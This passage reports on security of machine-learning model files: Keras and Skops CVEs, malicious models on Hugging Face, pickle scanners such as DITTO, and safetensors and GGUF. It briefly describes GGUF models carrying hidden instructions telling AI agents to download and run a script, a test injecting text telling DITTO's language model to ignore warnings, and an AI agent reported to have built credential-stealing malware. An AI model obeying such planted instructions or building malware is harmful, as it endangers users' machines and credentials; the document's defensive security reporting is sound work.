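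| CVE-2025-9905 | 7.3 | Run code from a Lambda layer in Keras's older file format | Safe mode also covers the older format, from version 3.11.3 |

CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 bypassed the fix for CVE-2025-1550. That fix stopped files from using functions in unrelated modules, but both attacks used powerful functions in Keras itself. Andrey Polkovnichenko of the security firm JFrog independently found the file-download problem. MITRE's warning that new gadgets keep turning up in permitted classes also applies to Keras, whose developers needed a denylist on top of the allowlist.

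CVE-2025-9905 arose because safe mode had never applied to HDF5, an older model format that Keras still reads. If a programmer loaded an HDF5 file with safe mode explicitly turned on, Keras ignored the setting without an error or a warning.

The researchers reported the HDF5 problem to Google's open-source security team, which closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team explained that after the earlier reports it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". It conceded that safe mode might be a poor name, and wrote that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". It added that it did not speak for the Keras developers. When the researchers contacted those developers directly, the developers accepted the report and extended safe mode to the older format.

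The Keras developers keep repairing safe mode as though people can rely on it, while Google's security team thinks no version of it would be reliable. Microsoft took a similar position on BinaryFormatter, but went on to remove it. The first fix for safe mode failed within months, so the security team's view seems right for files from strangers. Keeping safe mode on is still clearly better than turning it off.

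Users have to install the fixes themselves, and many seem not to have done so. Digregorio and colleagues found that after the release of Keras 3.9, some Keras 2 versions from 2023 were still downloaded more often than most versions of Keras 3. They don't regard this as rigorous proof, and some of those downloads probably come from automated systems that request one specific version.

### Skops and the limits of reviewing types

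Hugging Face introduced the Skops format in 2022 for models made with scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning. Skops describes a model in JSON, as Keras does, but it also involves the user in deciding what is safe. Before loading a file, the user can list the types in it that Skops doesn't already trust, review them, and pass back the ones to allow. Loading fails if the file contains an untrusted type that the user hasn't allowed.

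The same researchers found three flaws in Skops. In CVE-2025-54412 and CVE-2025-54413, the names Skops showed the user did not fully determine what it then used, so even someone who reviewed the list carefully could approve something that looked harmless and run an attacker's code. Skops' developers fixed both in version 0.12.0. CVE-2025-54886 was in the function that writes a model's documentation page. If the model file was not in the Skops format, the function silently loaded it with joblib, which is built on pickle. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to permit this explicitly.

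Digregorio and colleagues conclude from the flaws in Keras and Skops that the safety of loading a file depends on how much the file can express and how strictly the loader checks it, not on its format alone. The argument is weaker for formats that can hold only numbers, and the researchers' own comparison puts weights-only files among the safer choices.

### How safe the settings seem to users

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed machine learning practitioners, recruited through social media and direct contact. They did not tell participants that the study was about security. The results cover the 53 of 62 participants who had loaded or shared models. Participants saw short programs that load a shared model, identical except for one setting, and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each.

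| Setting | Average comfort | People worried about the file running code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, unrestricted loader | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only loader | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

The increases were unlikely to be due to chance, and the Keras increase was much larger. Nine of the 53 named cybersecurity as their main field, and only four of those nine were still worried about code execution with Keras safe mode on.

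Keras users gained the most confidence from safe mode, which Google's security team no longer regards as a reliable protection. Respondents were also relatively relaxed about PyTorch's unrestricted loader. The researchers suggest that the names may matter, since "safe mode" implies safety while "weights only" just describes the contents. Respondents may also have seen a risk in having to get the model's code separately, which the weights-only question mentioned. The survey did not test the same loader under different names, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

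It is reasonable to feel more comfortable with a safer setting, since these settings do stop the simplest attacks, and a score of 7.8 still leaves room for doubt. But if safe mode isn't enough to protect against a stranger's file, 45 of the 53 people were not worried enough about code execution. The sample is small, and the researchers treat the results as indicative.

They also asked about sites such as Hugging Face, which scan uploaded models. Knowing that a model came from such a site would make 39 of the 53 participants more comfortable loading it.

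## Scanning model files on Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file with an antivirus program and also checks pickle files for suspicious imports. According to ReversingLabs, a security firm, Hugging Face chose to allow pickle and make it as safe as possible, rather than ban it or do nothing. Scanning doesn't break anyone's models, because it doesn't change the files or the loaders. It also means a malicious pickle is as dangerous as before to anyone who ignores the scan result or relies on a wrong one.

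### Malicious models on the hub

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024) counts about 100 models with harmful code. PyTorch models were the most common, followed by Keras models. The one that worried JFrog most came from a new account. Loading it opened a connection to a remote server and gave whoever controlled that server a command line on the victim's machine.

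It isn't clear that this was an attack. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a near-identical model came with a note telling people not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine with fake passwords to the server. The connection lasted a day, and nobody sent a command. But Hugging Face blocked another model from the second account after several reports from users that it was dangerous.

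JFrog says its 100 models all contained real, harmful code, but it also says most "malicious" files on the hub come from researchers and bug hunters trying to show that code can run, for example by opening the calculator. The number of real attacks was therefore probably well below 100. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) counted 555,755 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024, so even 100 would be only about one in 5,500.

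In February 2025 ReversingLabs reported two more models that opened a remote command line when loaded. Neither had an "unsafe" label. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of a new method than an attack, since they didn't imitate any popular model. It had told Hugging Face about them on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed its scanner.

The cases from late 2026 look more like crime. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the firm Pluto Security found fake copies of Alibaba's language model Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

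On 24 November a new account published a fake version of Meta's Llama model that stole passwords and keys. JFrog traced the model to an AI agent, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had made it and published the agent's own credentials. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights, which drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

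Two days later, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories for *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. Two contained a Windows program for remote control, and the other three contained hidden instructions telling AI agents to download and run a script. Loading the models does not trigger either attack; a user or an agent has to run a command afterwards. The five models had 2,428 downloads, but "victims" in the title is too strong, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and many who downloaded a model may never have run the command. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five, but that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another source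 of models.

*SafePickle* (2026), which proposes its own scanner, cites 95% as the share of malicious models on Hugging Face that are pickle-based. That figure predates the GGUF cases, which contain no malicious pickle for a scanner to detect.

### How a scanner works

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub does this with the same Python tool that prints an instruction list. The hub collects the names of everything the file would import, shows them next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. For the pickled date in the first section, the hub would show one name, `date` from the module `datetime`.

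The tools differ in how they judge those names.

ModelScan, from the security firm Protect AI, uses a denylist. Protect AI's *ModelScan* describes the tool as reading a file byte by byte for known signs of unsafe code, which it ranks from low to critical. It also covers Keras and TensorFlow formats. A denylist tool would pass the date, since nobody lists dates as dangerous, but like WebLogic's denylist, it misses any threat that nobody has listed. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs calls denylists "not scalable or adaptable" as threats change.

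Fickling, a scanner from the security firm Trail of Bits, reports any import that isn't on its allowlist. The firm's staff examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories, found that most used the same few imports, and built a list for machine learning from the harmless ones (*Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025). In their own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and accepted 99% of the clean ones. They had made the malicious files by inserting harmful code into clean files. With this list, Fickling can also act as a restricted loader, checking each import while a file loads and stopping at the first that isn't allowed.

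PickleScan, the tool Hugging Face uses, combines the two lists, so it can classify a name as safe, dangerous or unknown.

### What the labels mean

Hugging Face's pickle scan labels a file "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". "Caution" presumably covers imports that are on neither the safe list nor the unsafe list. "Safe" means only that the scan found nothing suspicious. Hugging Face says that the scan is "not 100% foolproof", that it maintains the lists on a best-effort basis, and that users are responsible for checking files themselves.

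The antivirus scan has separate badges, "ok" and "infected". Hugging Face notes that its antivirus program doesn't detect pickle attacks, so an "ok" badge is no reason to trust a pickle. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with neither badge may be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have failed. The hub's documentation also lists scanners from Protect AI and JFrog.

If any file in a repository is unsafe, the page shows a warning. JFrog noted in 2024 that people could still download the file.

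Qin and colleagues collected the labels on files in their sample of recent popular repositories. Of 8,859 files with a pickle scan result, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 pickle files had no result. The researchers inspected those 685 and the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious, so every "unsafe" label in the sample was a false alarm. Most of these labels were on models derived from YOLO, the image recognition software. The researchers didn't inspect the files labelled "safe" or "caution", so the study can't show how many of those labels were right.

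A third of the scanned files had a "caution" label, often enough that users may ignore it.

### DITTO

Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on the 706 harmless files they had inspected, and it wrongly flagged 177 of them (25.1%). That rate isn't an estimate for the whole hub, because the 706 include the 21 files that Hugging Face had already labelled "unsafe". Without those, the rate is about 23%.

Most of these errors come from judging a function by its name. For example, Python's built-in `getattr` function fetches a named part of an object. YOLO files use it to fetch a piece of the model, but an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous. A scanner that looks only at names has to flag both uses or neither.

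DITTO, the researchers' own scanner, also takes into account what the file does with each function. It works in four steps:

1. It opens the file with the loading function a user would choose, but takes over before Python's pickle machine starts.
2. It works through the instructions itself. It carries out the routine ones, but when the file asks to import something, call a function or alter an existing object, DITTO only records the request and what it depends on.
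3. It discards steps that involve only functions on PyTorch's restricted-loader allowlist. This shortens the record by 88.9% on average.
4. It passes the rest to a language model, which explains how the file uses each unfamiliar function and decides whether this looks like rebuilding a model.

For a YOLO file, the language model finds that `getattr` fetches part of the model and nothing else happens, so it labels the file probably harmless. For one malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 recorded steps to two, which showed the file passing its own text to a function that runs text as code.

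The researchers tested the four tools on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. They ran DITTO three times and averaged the results, since a language model's output can vary between runs.

| Scanner | Files it could scan, of 1,051 | Benign files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
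| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls as false alarms or misses increase. It equals 2C / (2C + A + M), where C is the number of malicious files caught, A the number of false alarms and M the number of misses. PickleScan caught every malicious file it could scan, but its false alarms far outnumber the 92 malicious files, so its F1 is lower than that of ModelScan, which missed seven.

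The percentages leave out files that a tool failed to scan. A malicious file that ModelScan couldn't read counts as neither caught nor missed, which makes the older tools look better.

Fickling's 99.5% seems to contradict Trail of Bits' claim that it accepts 99% of clean files, probably because the two tests used different allowlists. Qin and colleagues used Fickling's default list, which permits only a few of Python's built-in types, while Trail of Bits used the one for machine learning. The table is therefore accurate for someone who runs Fickling with no options, but unfair to Fickling as a careful user would configure it.

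### Limits of the benchmark

Qin and colleagues chose the files, decided which were malicious and wrote some of the malicious ones. They took others from the PickleBall collection, and moved one file out of its malicious group after running it in isolation and finding it harmless. This was sensible, but an outside group might have decided some cases differently. The benign files include the 21 that Hugging Face's scanner had already wrongly flagged, which biases the comparison against PickleScan. The malicious files either predate DITTO or illustrate weaknesses in other tools, so almost none tests how an attacker would try to fool DITTO.

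The researchers tried one such attack, adding text to a harmful file to tell the language model to ignore warnings. DITTO still reported the file as malicious, but the researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

DITTO's results also depend on which language model it uses. The default is an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly obvious, harmless demonstrations. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. The default model raised 20 false alarms over the three runs, and in seven of them its verdict contradicted its own explanation of the file. The default setup sends part of each file's record to an outside service, which may rule it out for confidential models.

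Malicious files make up about one in eleven files in the benchmark but are much rarer on the hub. If one pickle in 1,000 were malicious, DITTO's error rate would produce about seven false alarms for every real one, and PickleScan's would produce nearly 290.

### The case for scanning and against it

Scanning helps people who have to load old pickle files, because it requires nothing from the model's publisher and works before any code runs. PickleScan flagged every malicious file it could read in the benchmark, so it catches crude attacks. McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center in February 2025, advised people to start with ModelScan and take a close look at Fickling. Protect AI recommends scanning a model before first use, after training and again before deployment, in case someone has altered the file in storage.

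The argument against scanning is that it gives false assurance. Researchers have repeatedly got malicious files past the scanners, and vendors have patched the flaws afterwards. Yet users see a "safe" label that looks conclusive, and most people in the survey by Digregorio and colleagues said that such scanning would reassure them. *SafePickle* also objects that scanners leave the final decision to the user, who rarely knows enough to make it.

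The cases described above don't show how much Hugging Face's own scanning catches. Outside researchers reported all of them, and if the hub quietly removes a file that its scanner has flagged, nobody writes a report about it.

Scanning seems more useful to the hub's staff than to its users. Staff can investigate an alarm, compare it with others and remove a model for everyone, while a user gets a label and a list of Python names. The PickleBall tests showed that PyTorch's restricted loader protects users better than scanning when it can load the model. Users most need a scanner for the models the loader rejects, such as YOLO's, but those are also the models most likely to set off a false alarm.

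## Safetensors and GGUF as replacements for pickle

Scanners and restricted loaders are meant to make pickle files safer to open. Data-only formats avoid the problem because their files contain no instructions for a loader to carry out. Hugging Face released one such format, safetensors, in September 2022. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, released another, GGUF, in August 2023.

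### A safetensors file, byte by byte

According to the format description on Docs.rs, which hosts documentation for Rust libraries, a safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes are an integer that gives the length of the header. The header follows, as JSON text with an entry for each tensor. The rest of the file contains the tensors' raw numbers.

The library's source code, also on Docs.rs, includes a tiny example file with one tensor called "test", a grid of two rows and two columns. Its header is a single line:

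```
{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

The `dtype` entry gives the type of number, here whole numbers of 32 bits, or four bytes, each. The `shape` entry gives the size of the grid. The `data_offsets` entry gives the position where the tensor's bytes start and the position just after they end, counting from the start of the third part. If the grid holds the numbers 1 to 4, the whole file looks like this:

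| Bytes | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 60, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | The header is 60 bytes long |
| 8 to 67 | The line of JSON above | One tensor, its type, shape and position |
| 68 to 83 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | The four numbers |

Each number is stored with its least significant byte first, so 1 appears as 1, 0, 0, 0. To fetch the tensor, a program reads the header length, 60, parses the next 60 bytes as JSON and looks up "test". It then goes to byte 68, reads 16 bytes and treats them as a two-by-two grid. A real model's header has hundreds or thousands of entries, but the steps are the same.

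Before handing over any numbers, the reader checks that the header is consistent with the file. For every tensor it requires

end − start = (product of the shape) × (bits per number) ÷ 8

which here gives 16 − 0 = 2 × 2 × 32 ÷ 8. Each tensor must begin exactly where the one before it ended, and the last must end where the file ends (8 + 60 + 16 = 84 bytes). The reader also rejects headers longer than 100 million bytes, presumably so that a hostile file can't make a program parse an enormous text.

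### Why the header cannot name code

Whoever makes a safetensors file chooses the names in its header. The library's loan record with a type tag, which was also JSON, contained such names too, and it was dangerous because the loader used the name to find a class. The safetensors reader uses a tensor's name only as a label. When a program requests "test", the reader returns the numbers stored under that name without looking for a class or function called "test". Naming a tensor after a function that starts other programs therefore doesn't make the reader run that function.

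The `dtype` entry resembles a type tag because it determines how the reader interprets the bytes, but its value must come from a fixed list of number formats built into the reader. Keras also describes its models in JSON, but its descriptions name the class to build for each layer, and researchers found ways to abuse this.

The header can also contain one metadata entry, which maps strings to strings. Someone could store code there, but the library would return it as a string, and it would do harm only if the program using the library ran it.

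The drawback of this design is that a safetensors file is not a complete model. Like PyTorch's state dict, it supplies numbers for a model that the program creates from code it already has, usually a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers.

### The same tensor in GGUF

GGUF files describe their contents in binary fields instead of JSON. A minimal file with the same tensor and no metadata would look like this:

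| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | The letters GGUF |
| 4 to 7 | The version of the format, 3 |
| 8 to 15 | The number of tensors, 1 |
| 16 to 23 | The number of metadata entries, 0 |
| 24 to 67 | The tensor's name, number of dimensions, size in each dimension, number type and position |
| 68 to 95 | Padding |
| 96 to 111 | The four numbers |

The padding makes the numbers start at a multiple of 32 bytes, which suits the processor.

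A GGUF file's metadata includes the name of the model's architecture, settings such as the number of layers, the vocabulary and often a chat template (a small program, discussed with other templates in a later section). One GGUF file is therefore enough to run a language model, whereas a safetensors model normally comes with separate files for its settings and vocabulary. GGUF also has many compressed number types, which help large models fit on a laptop.

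GGUF metadata values can only be numbers, booleans, text or lists of these. The architecture name must match one built into llama.cpp, or loading fails with an error. Qin and colleagues therefore group GGUF with safetensors as a data-based format. Consistent with this, loading the malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in November 2026 triggered nothing.

### Faster loading

Safetensors stores numbers in the form a program needs in memory. The operating system can therefore map the file into the program's memory, and the program can use the numbers without first copying them or running instructions to rebuild them. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports a speedup of around 100 times when loading to a CPU. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models, was promoting the format at the time, and the speedup on other hardware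 may be quite different.

A program can also load part of a model, because the header gives the position of every tensor. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how to request a range of columns from one tensor. When several graphics processors share a large model, each can therefore load only its own portion.

When the library writes a file, it pads the end of the header with spaces to a multiple of eight bytes and stores the tensors with the largest number types first. Both steps align the numbers in memory and exist only for speed. The library would pad the example's 60-byte header to 64 bytes, but it can read either version.

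Speed was probably a major reason people switched from pickle to safetensors. Safetensors files load faster and work in PyTorch, TensorFlow and other libraries, which benefited even users who had never heard of pickle's dangers. Ruby programmers who upgraded to Psych 4, by contrast, got safer loading along with new errors.

### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI wanted an outside review of safetensors before they made it the default. Two consultants from Trail of Bits, the firm behind Fickling, examined the library over five days in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings, none of high severity. Three were medium, three low, three informational and one of undetermined severity.

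Several findings concerned malformed files that the reader should have refused. For example, it accepted files with extra data after the last tensor. Someone could use this to make a file valid in two formats, which one program loads as a safetensors model and another loads as a different model in Keras format. The auditors demonstrated the idea with their own report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing four sample files. To prevent this trick, the current reader requires the last tensor to end where the file ends.

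Other findings came from the choice of JSON, whose standard doesn't specify how a program should handle a repeated name. Hugging Face's reader refused such a file, but the auditors noted that most other JSON software silently keeps either the first entry or the last, so two programs could get different numbers from the same file. The auditors recommended a binary header in a future version, and a signature and version number at the start of the file before safetensors spread further. Safetensors still has none of these, while GGUF, which came out three months after the audit, has all three.

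The safetensors specification requires the header to start with a curly bracket. But the check is commented out in the library's source code, with a note to add it at version 0.4.0, which the library passed long ago.

EleutherAI emphasised in its announcement of the results that the auditors had found no critical flaw that let a file run code, and reported that the developers had fixed the missing checks and added tests. The announcement's title is more positive than the audit, which rated the library's arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak. But those weaknesses mostly led to crashes or to two programs reading the same file differently, whereas a pickle file could run any code, so the recommendation to switch seems right.

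The format's design is a better reason for confidence than the audit, because the code that reads a file never looks up or calls anything named in it. Some later descriptions overstate what the audit showed. kshirol-dev's tutorial *File Formats*, for example, describes it as confirming that the format cannot execute arbitrary code. Two people can't establish that in a week, and EleutherAI itself wrote that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

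### Automatic conversion

The finding with undetermined severity concerned a conversion script in the same project, which turns PyTorch files into safetensors. Converting a file requires loading it, and the script used PyTorch's unrestricted loader, so a malicious pickle would run its code on the machine doing the conversion. The auditors left the severity undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its own servers.

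Hugging Face has offered a conversion service, in which a bot converts a model's pickle files and sends the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. In February 2024 Eoin Wickens and Kasimir Schulz of the security firm HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could compromise this service. According to Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024), the attacker could then propose changes to any repository under the bot's name and tamper with models during conversion. Owners would have had little reason to suspect a proposal from Hugging Face's own bot. A converted file still couldn't run code when loaded, but its numbers might differ from those the owner had published.

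A conversion service is unusually exposed to malicious pickle files because its job is to open files from strangers. It needs a restricted loader or strong isolation, preferably both. The machine that opens the files should not hold the credentials its bot uses to propose changes.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) found that adoption of Safetensors was growing and that Hugging Face's conversion tool had made many of the switches. Most developers ignored the tool's pull requests, but it could still have made many switches if it sent a great many requests. When an owner ignores a request, the repository's main files stay unchanged.

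The same researchers found that many developers had trouble using safetensors but were eager to learn about it. The ignored requests therefore look more like neglect than opposition. This is a good argument for changing software defaults, since the owners of neglected projects won't act on proposals.

### Library defaults

Transformers, the library that most people use to load language models from Hugging Face, moved to safetensors in stages. At first it preferred a safetensors file if the user had the safetensors library installed. After the audit, its developers made that library a required dependency. A reviewer of the change pointed out on GitHub that it affected loading, while Transformers still saved models in PyTorch's format.

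The delay was deliberate. According to EleutherAI's announcement, saving would change a few months later, once enough users had the library to open new models even with fairly old versions of Transformers.

Other libraries followed, including Sentence Transformers, which turns sentences into lists of numbers for searching and comparison. Some of its components could only save pickle files until a change described on GitHub gave all of them an option to save as safetensors, on by default. LSTM components needed special treatment because PyTorch rearranges their numbers internally when they move to a graphics processor. Developers who reported trouble with safetensors may well have run into similar problems.

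Transformers 5.0.0, released in January 2026, went further. *Transformers v5 release notes* describes this version, the first major one in five years, as removing many features that the developers had long discouraged. The function that saves a model no longer accepts the setting that switched back to the old format, according to alm0stsurely's *The Breaking Change* (2026). The Coatless Professor's *Transformers Cheatsheet* lists safetensors weights among the files that the function writes.

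The removal broke the export function of LlamaFactory, a popular tool for adapting language models, because the tool still passed the old setting to Transformers. The fix that alm0stsurely describes passes the setting only to older versions of Transformers. A user who asks LlamaFactory for the old format while running version 5 presumably now gets safetensors instead.

PyTorch's basic functions for saving and loading still use pickle by default, according to its May 2026 documentation. A model saved with the standard one-line call is therefore a pickle file, although PyTorch uses its restricted loader by default when opening it.

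In March 2026, Hugging Face gave the safetensors project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many open-source projects. *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (Hugging Face, 8 April 2026) announced that the foundation now holds the project's trademark, repository and governance. Safetensors is in the same part of the foundation as PyTorch. Hugging Face is working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may use safetensors in its core, but there is no date for this.

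Users' files and programs work as they did before the move. Two maintainers from Hugging Face still run the project day to day, but its new owner is neutral, which probably makes it easier for PyTorch to depend on the format. Outsiders also now have a documented way to become maintainers. The roadmap includes support for more compressed number types and faster loading across several processors.

### How many models still use pickle

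Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3%, but they excluded older repositories.

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories examined | 16,661 of any age, in March 2025 | 10,023 created from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Minimum popularity | 1,000 downloads a month | More than 1,000 downloads a month |
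| How they recognised pickle | File extensions | Hugging Face's scan results, then their own checks |
| Repositories containing pickle | 44.9% | 9.3% |

That difference alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a site has 900 older repositories, half of them with pickle files, and 100 new ones, nine of them with pickle files. Counting all the repositories gives 459 out of 1,000 with pickle files, or about 46%, while counting only the new ones on the same day gives 9%. The two percentages from Hugging Face therefore don't form a time series, and neither gives the share among all popular models at the end of 2026.

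Kellas and colleagues compiled a time series of ten measurements over about two years. The first seven, from January to October 2023, came from two existing datasets, and the researchers collected the other three directly from Hugging Face between August 2024 and March 2025. The number of repositories above the popularity threshold rose from 2,296 to 16,661. Pickle downloads also rose, but the whole site was growing, so the increase doesn't show that pickle's share was growing.

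Repositories with pickle files had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, but about 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors. Hugging Face counts downloads per repository, and Transformers prefers the safetensors copy when there is one, so many of those 1.7 billion downloads probably never involved opening a pickle.

The share of popular repositories that offered only pickle matters more, because their users had no alternative. Kellas and colleagues put it at 21% in early 2025, but they also give a count of 4,553, which would be 27% of 16,661, and they don't explain the difference. These repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

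File extensions are a rough guide to format, as Kellas and colleagues acknowledge. Qin and colleagues found 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle, but 580 of them, about 6%, were not pickles. Counting by extension can also miss pickles. Kellas and colleagues counted `.ckpt` files as "other", though these often contain pickles.

New releases have mostly moved away from pickle, but some well-resourced companies still use it. The 929 recent repositories with pickle contained 9,544 pickle files. The most popular of these files came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month, and NVIDIA and IBM had also published new ones.

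A study presented in October 2026 may give a better view of the trend because it repeats one method at every date. Guo (2026), a doctoral researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, counted how often 41 formats appeared among 10,000 Hugging Face models at each of 39 points in time. The study covers 56,533 models in total, far fewer than 39 times 10,000, so many must appear in several snapshots. The talk's abstract describes this design but gives no percentages.

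### Old copies, training files and models that are more than tensors

Publishers often keep the pickle copy when they add safetensors, so that older programs still work. Meta's Llama 3.1 has such a copy, while Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 were released in safetensors. A leftover pickle is harmless to people whose software loads the safer file, but it remains a risk for anyone whose software requests the old filename. An attacker who gained control of the repository could replace the pickle without touching the file that most people use.

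Pickle files also reappear when other people adapt a model. Kellas and colleagues found modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had included a pickle file of their training settings. The file is not needed to run the model. Ordinary settings such as the learning rate could be stored as JSON, but the training software saved them as a Python object for convenience.

Training files are harder to replace. To continue an interrupted training run, a program needs the model's numbers, the state of the optimizer (the part that adjusts those numbers), the position in the training data and the state of the random number generator. PyTorch's ordinary saving function can store all of this in one nested Python object. With safetensors, a programmer has to put the tensors in one file and the remaining values in another, such as a JSON file, then write code to recombine them.

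Even for plain tensors, safetensors can't record everything that PyTorch's pickle format can. Some models use the same numbers in two places, and pickle records that they are shared. A safetensors file can't give two names to the same bytes, because each tensor must start where the previous one ended. The program that saves the model must either store the numbers twice or leave out one of the names and rely on the model's code to restore the link. Hugging Face's documentation covers shared tensors on a separate page.

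Some libraries save whole objects of their own classes, as in the flair and YOLO models that PyTorch's restricted loader refuses. To use safetensors, their maintainers would have to separate the numbers from the objects and write code to rebuild the objects from plain values. Kellas and colleagues expect pickle, safetensors and GGUF to continue to coexist because people value pickle's flexibility, safetensors' security and GGUF's speed.

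### Bugs in the readers

A data-only file can still harm a program if the code that reads it has a bug. The usual danger is memory corruption, which also affected PyTorch's restricted loader. This differs from insecure deserialization because a malformed data file can run code only through a programming mistake, whereas the pickle format permits files to run code.

Safetensors and GGUF both leave room for such mistakes because each file states the sizes of its own tensors. The reader multiplies a tensor's dimensions to calculate how much space it needs, and a very large result may not fit in the processor's number type. The processor then keeps only part of the result, which can look like a reasonable size. The auditors found that safetensors' reader did not guard against this in 2023, but the current version does.

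The consequences of a bug in a file reader depend partly on its programming language. Hugging Face wrote the safetensors reader in Rust, which checks that each access to a block of memory is within bounds and stops the program if it isn't. In the audit, a file with a false size could therefore crash a program but not overwrite its memory. Llama.cpp's GGUF reader uses C and C++, which do not make that check automatically. In CVE-2024-21802, from February 2024, a crafted GGUF file could make llama.cpp write past the end of a block of memory and possibly run an attacker's code.

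The protection also covers only the loading of the tensors. The auditors noted that safetensors does not check for special values such as infinity or "not a number", which can spoil later calculations, and other software that uses the tensors may have memory bugs.

Bugs in safetensors and GGUF readers are easier to fix than pickle. A developer can add a missing size check that rejects only malformed files, so legitimate models still load and users have no reason to turn the check off.

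## Pickle between the parts of a model server

A company can keep all its models in safetensors and still unpickle data constantly, because software that runs large models consists of several processes, many of which send each other pickled Python objects over a network connection. An outsider who can reach such a connection can run code with a single message, without tricking anyone into downloading a malicious model.

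### Why a model server has parts

A large model needs several graphics processors, sometimes spread over several machines, and a server typically runs a separate process for each processor. Another process receives users' requests, and a scheduler groups them into batches. To run faster, some servers also turn images into numbers in a separate process, and some keep a shared cache of intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation before every reply.

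Separate processes also make it quicker to recover from a crash. When the developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source model server, timed its startup with a very large model, reading the weights from disk took about 495 seconds, or 94% of the total (LMSYS, *Fast Engine Recovery*, 2026). They now offer a separate process that holds the weights in memory while the rest of the server restarts.

Processes don't normally share memory, so they have to exchange data as bytes. Many model servers use ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version can send a whole object with one line at each end:

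```
socket.send_pyobj(loan)
loan = socket.recv_pyobj()
```

The first line pickles the library's loan record and the second unpickles it. JSON would need conversion code for each kind of message and is poorly suited to sending tensors. Orca Security describes pickle as the easiest option for projects that move fast and care mainly about performance.

Using pickle between the parts of a model server is fairly safe if only the server's own processes can connect. A socket that listens on the local address accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, but if it listens on all network interfaces, anyone who can reach the machine can try to connect. ZeroMQ doesn't check who is sending unless the programmer sets that up. Most of the flaws below combine pickle, no check on the sender and a socket that other machines can reach.

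### Llama Stack and vLLM

In 2024 researchers at the security firm Oligo found all three in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Meta replaced pickle with a JSON-based format that October (Lumelsky, *ShadowMQ*, 2025). The flaw, CVE-2024-50050, has two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3 (The Hacker News, 2025). The scores probably differ because the scorers made different assumptions about how easily a stranger could reach the socket.

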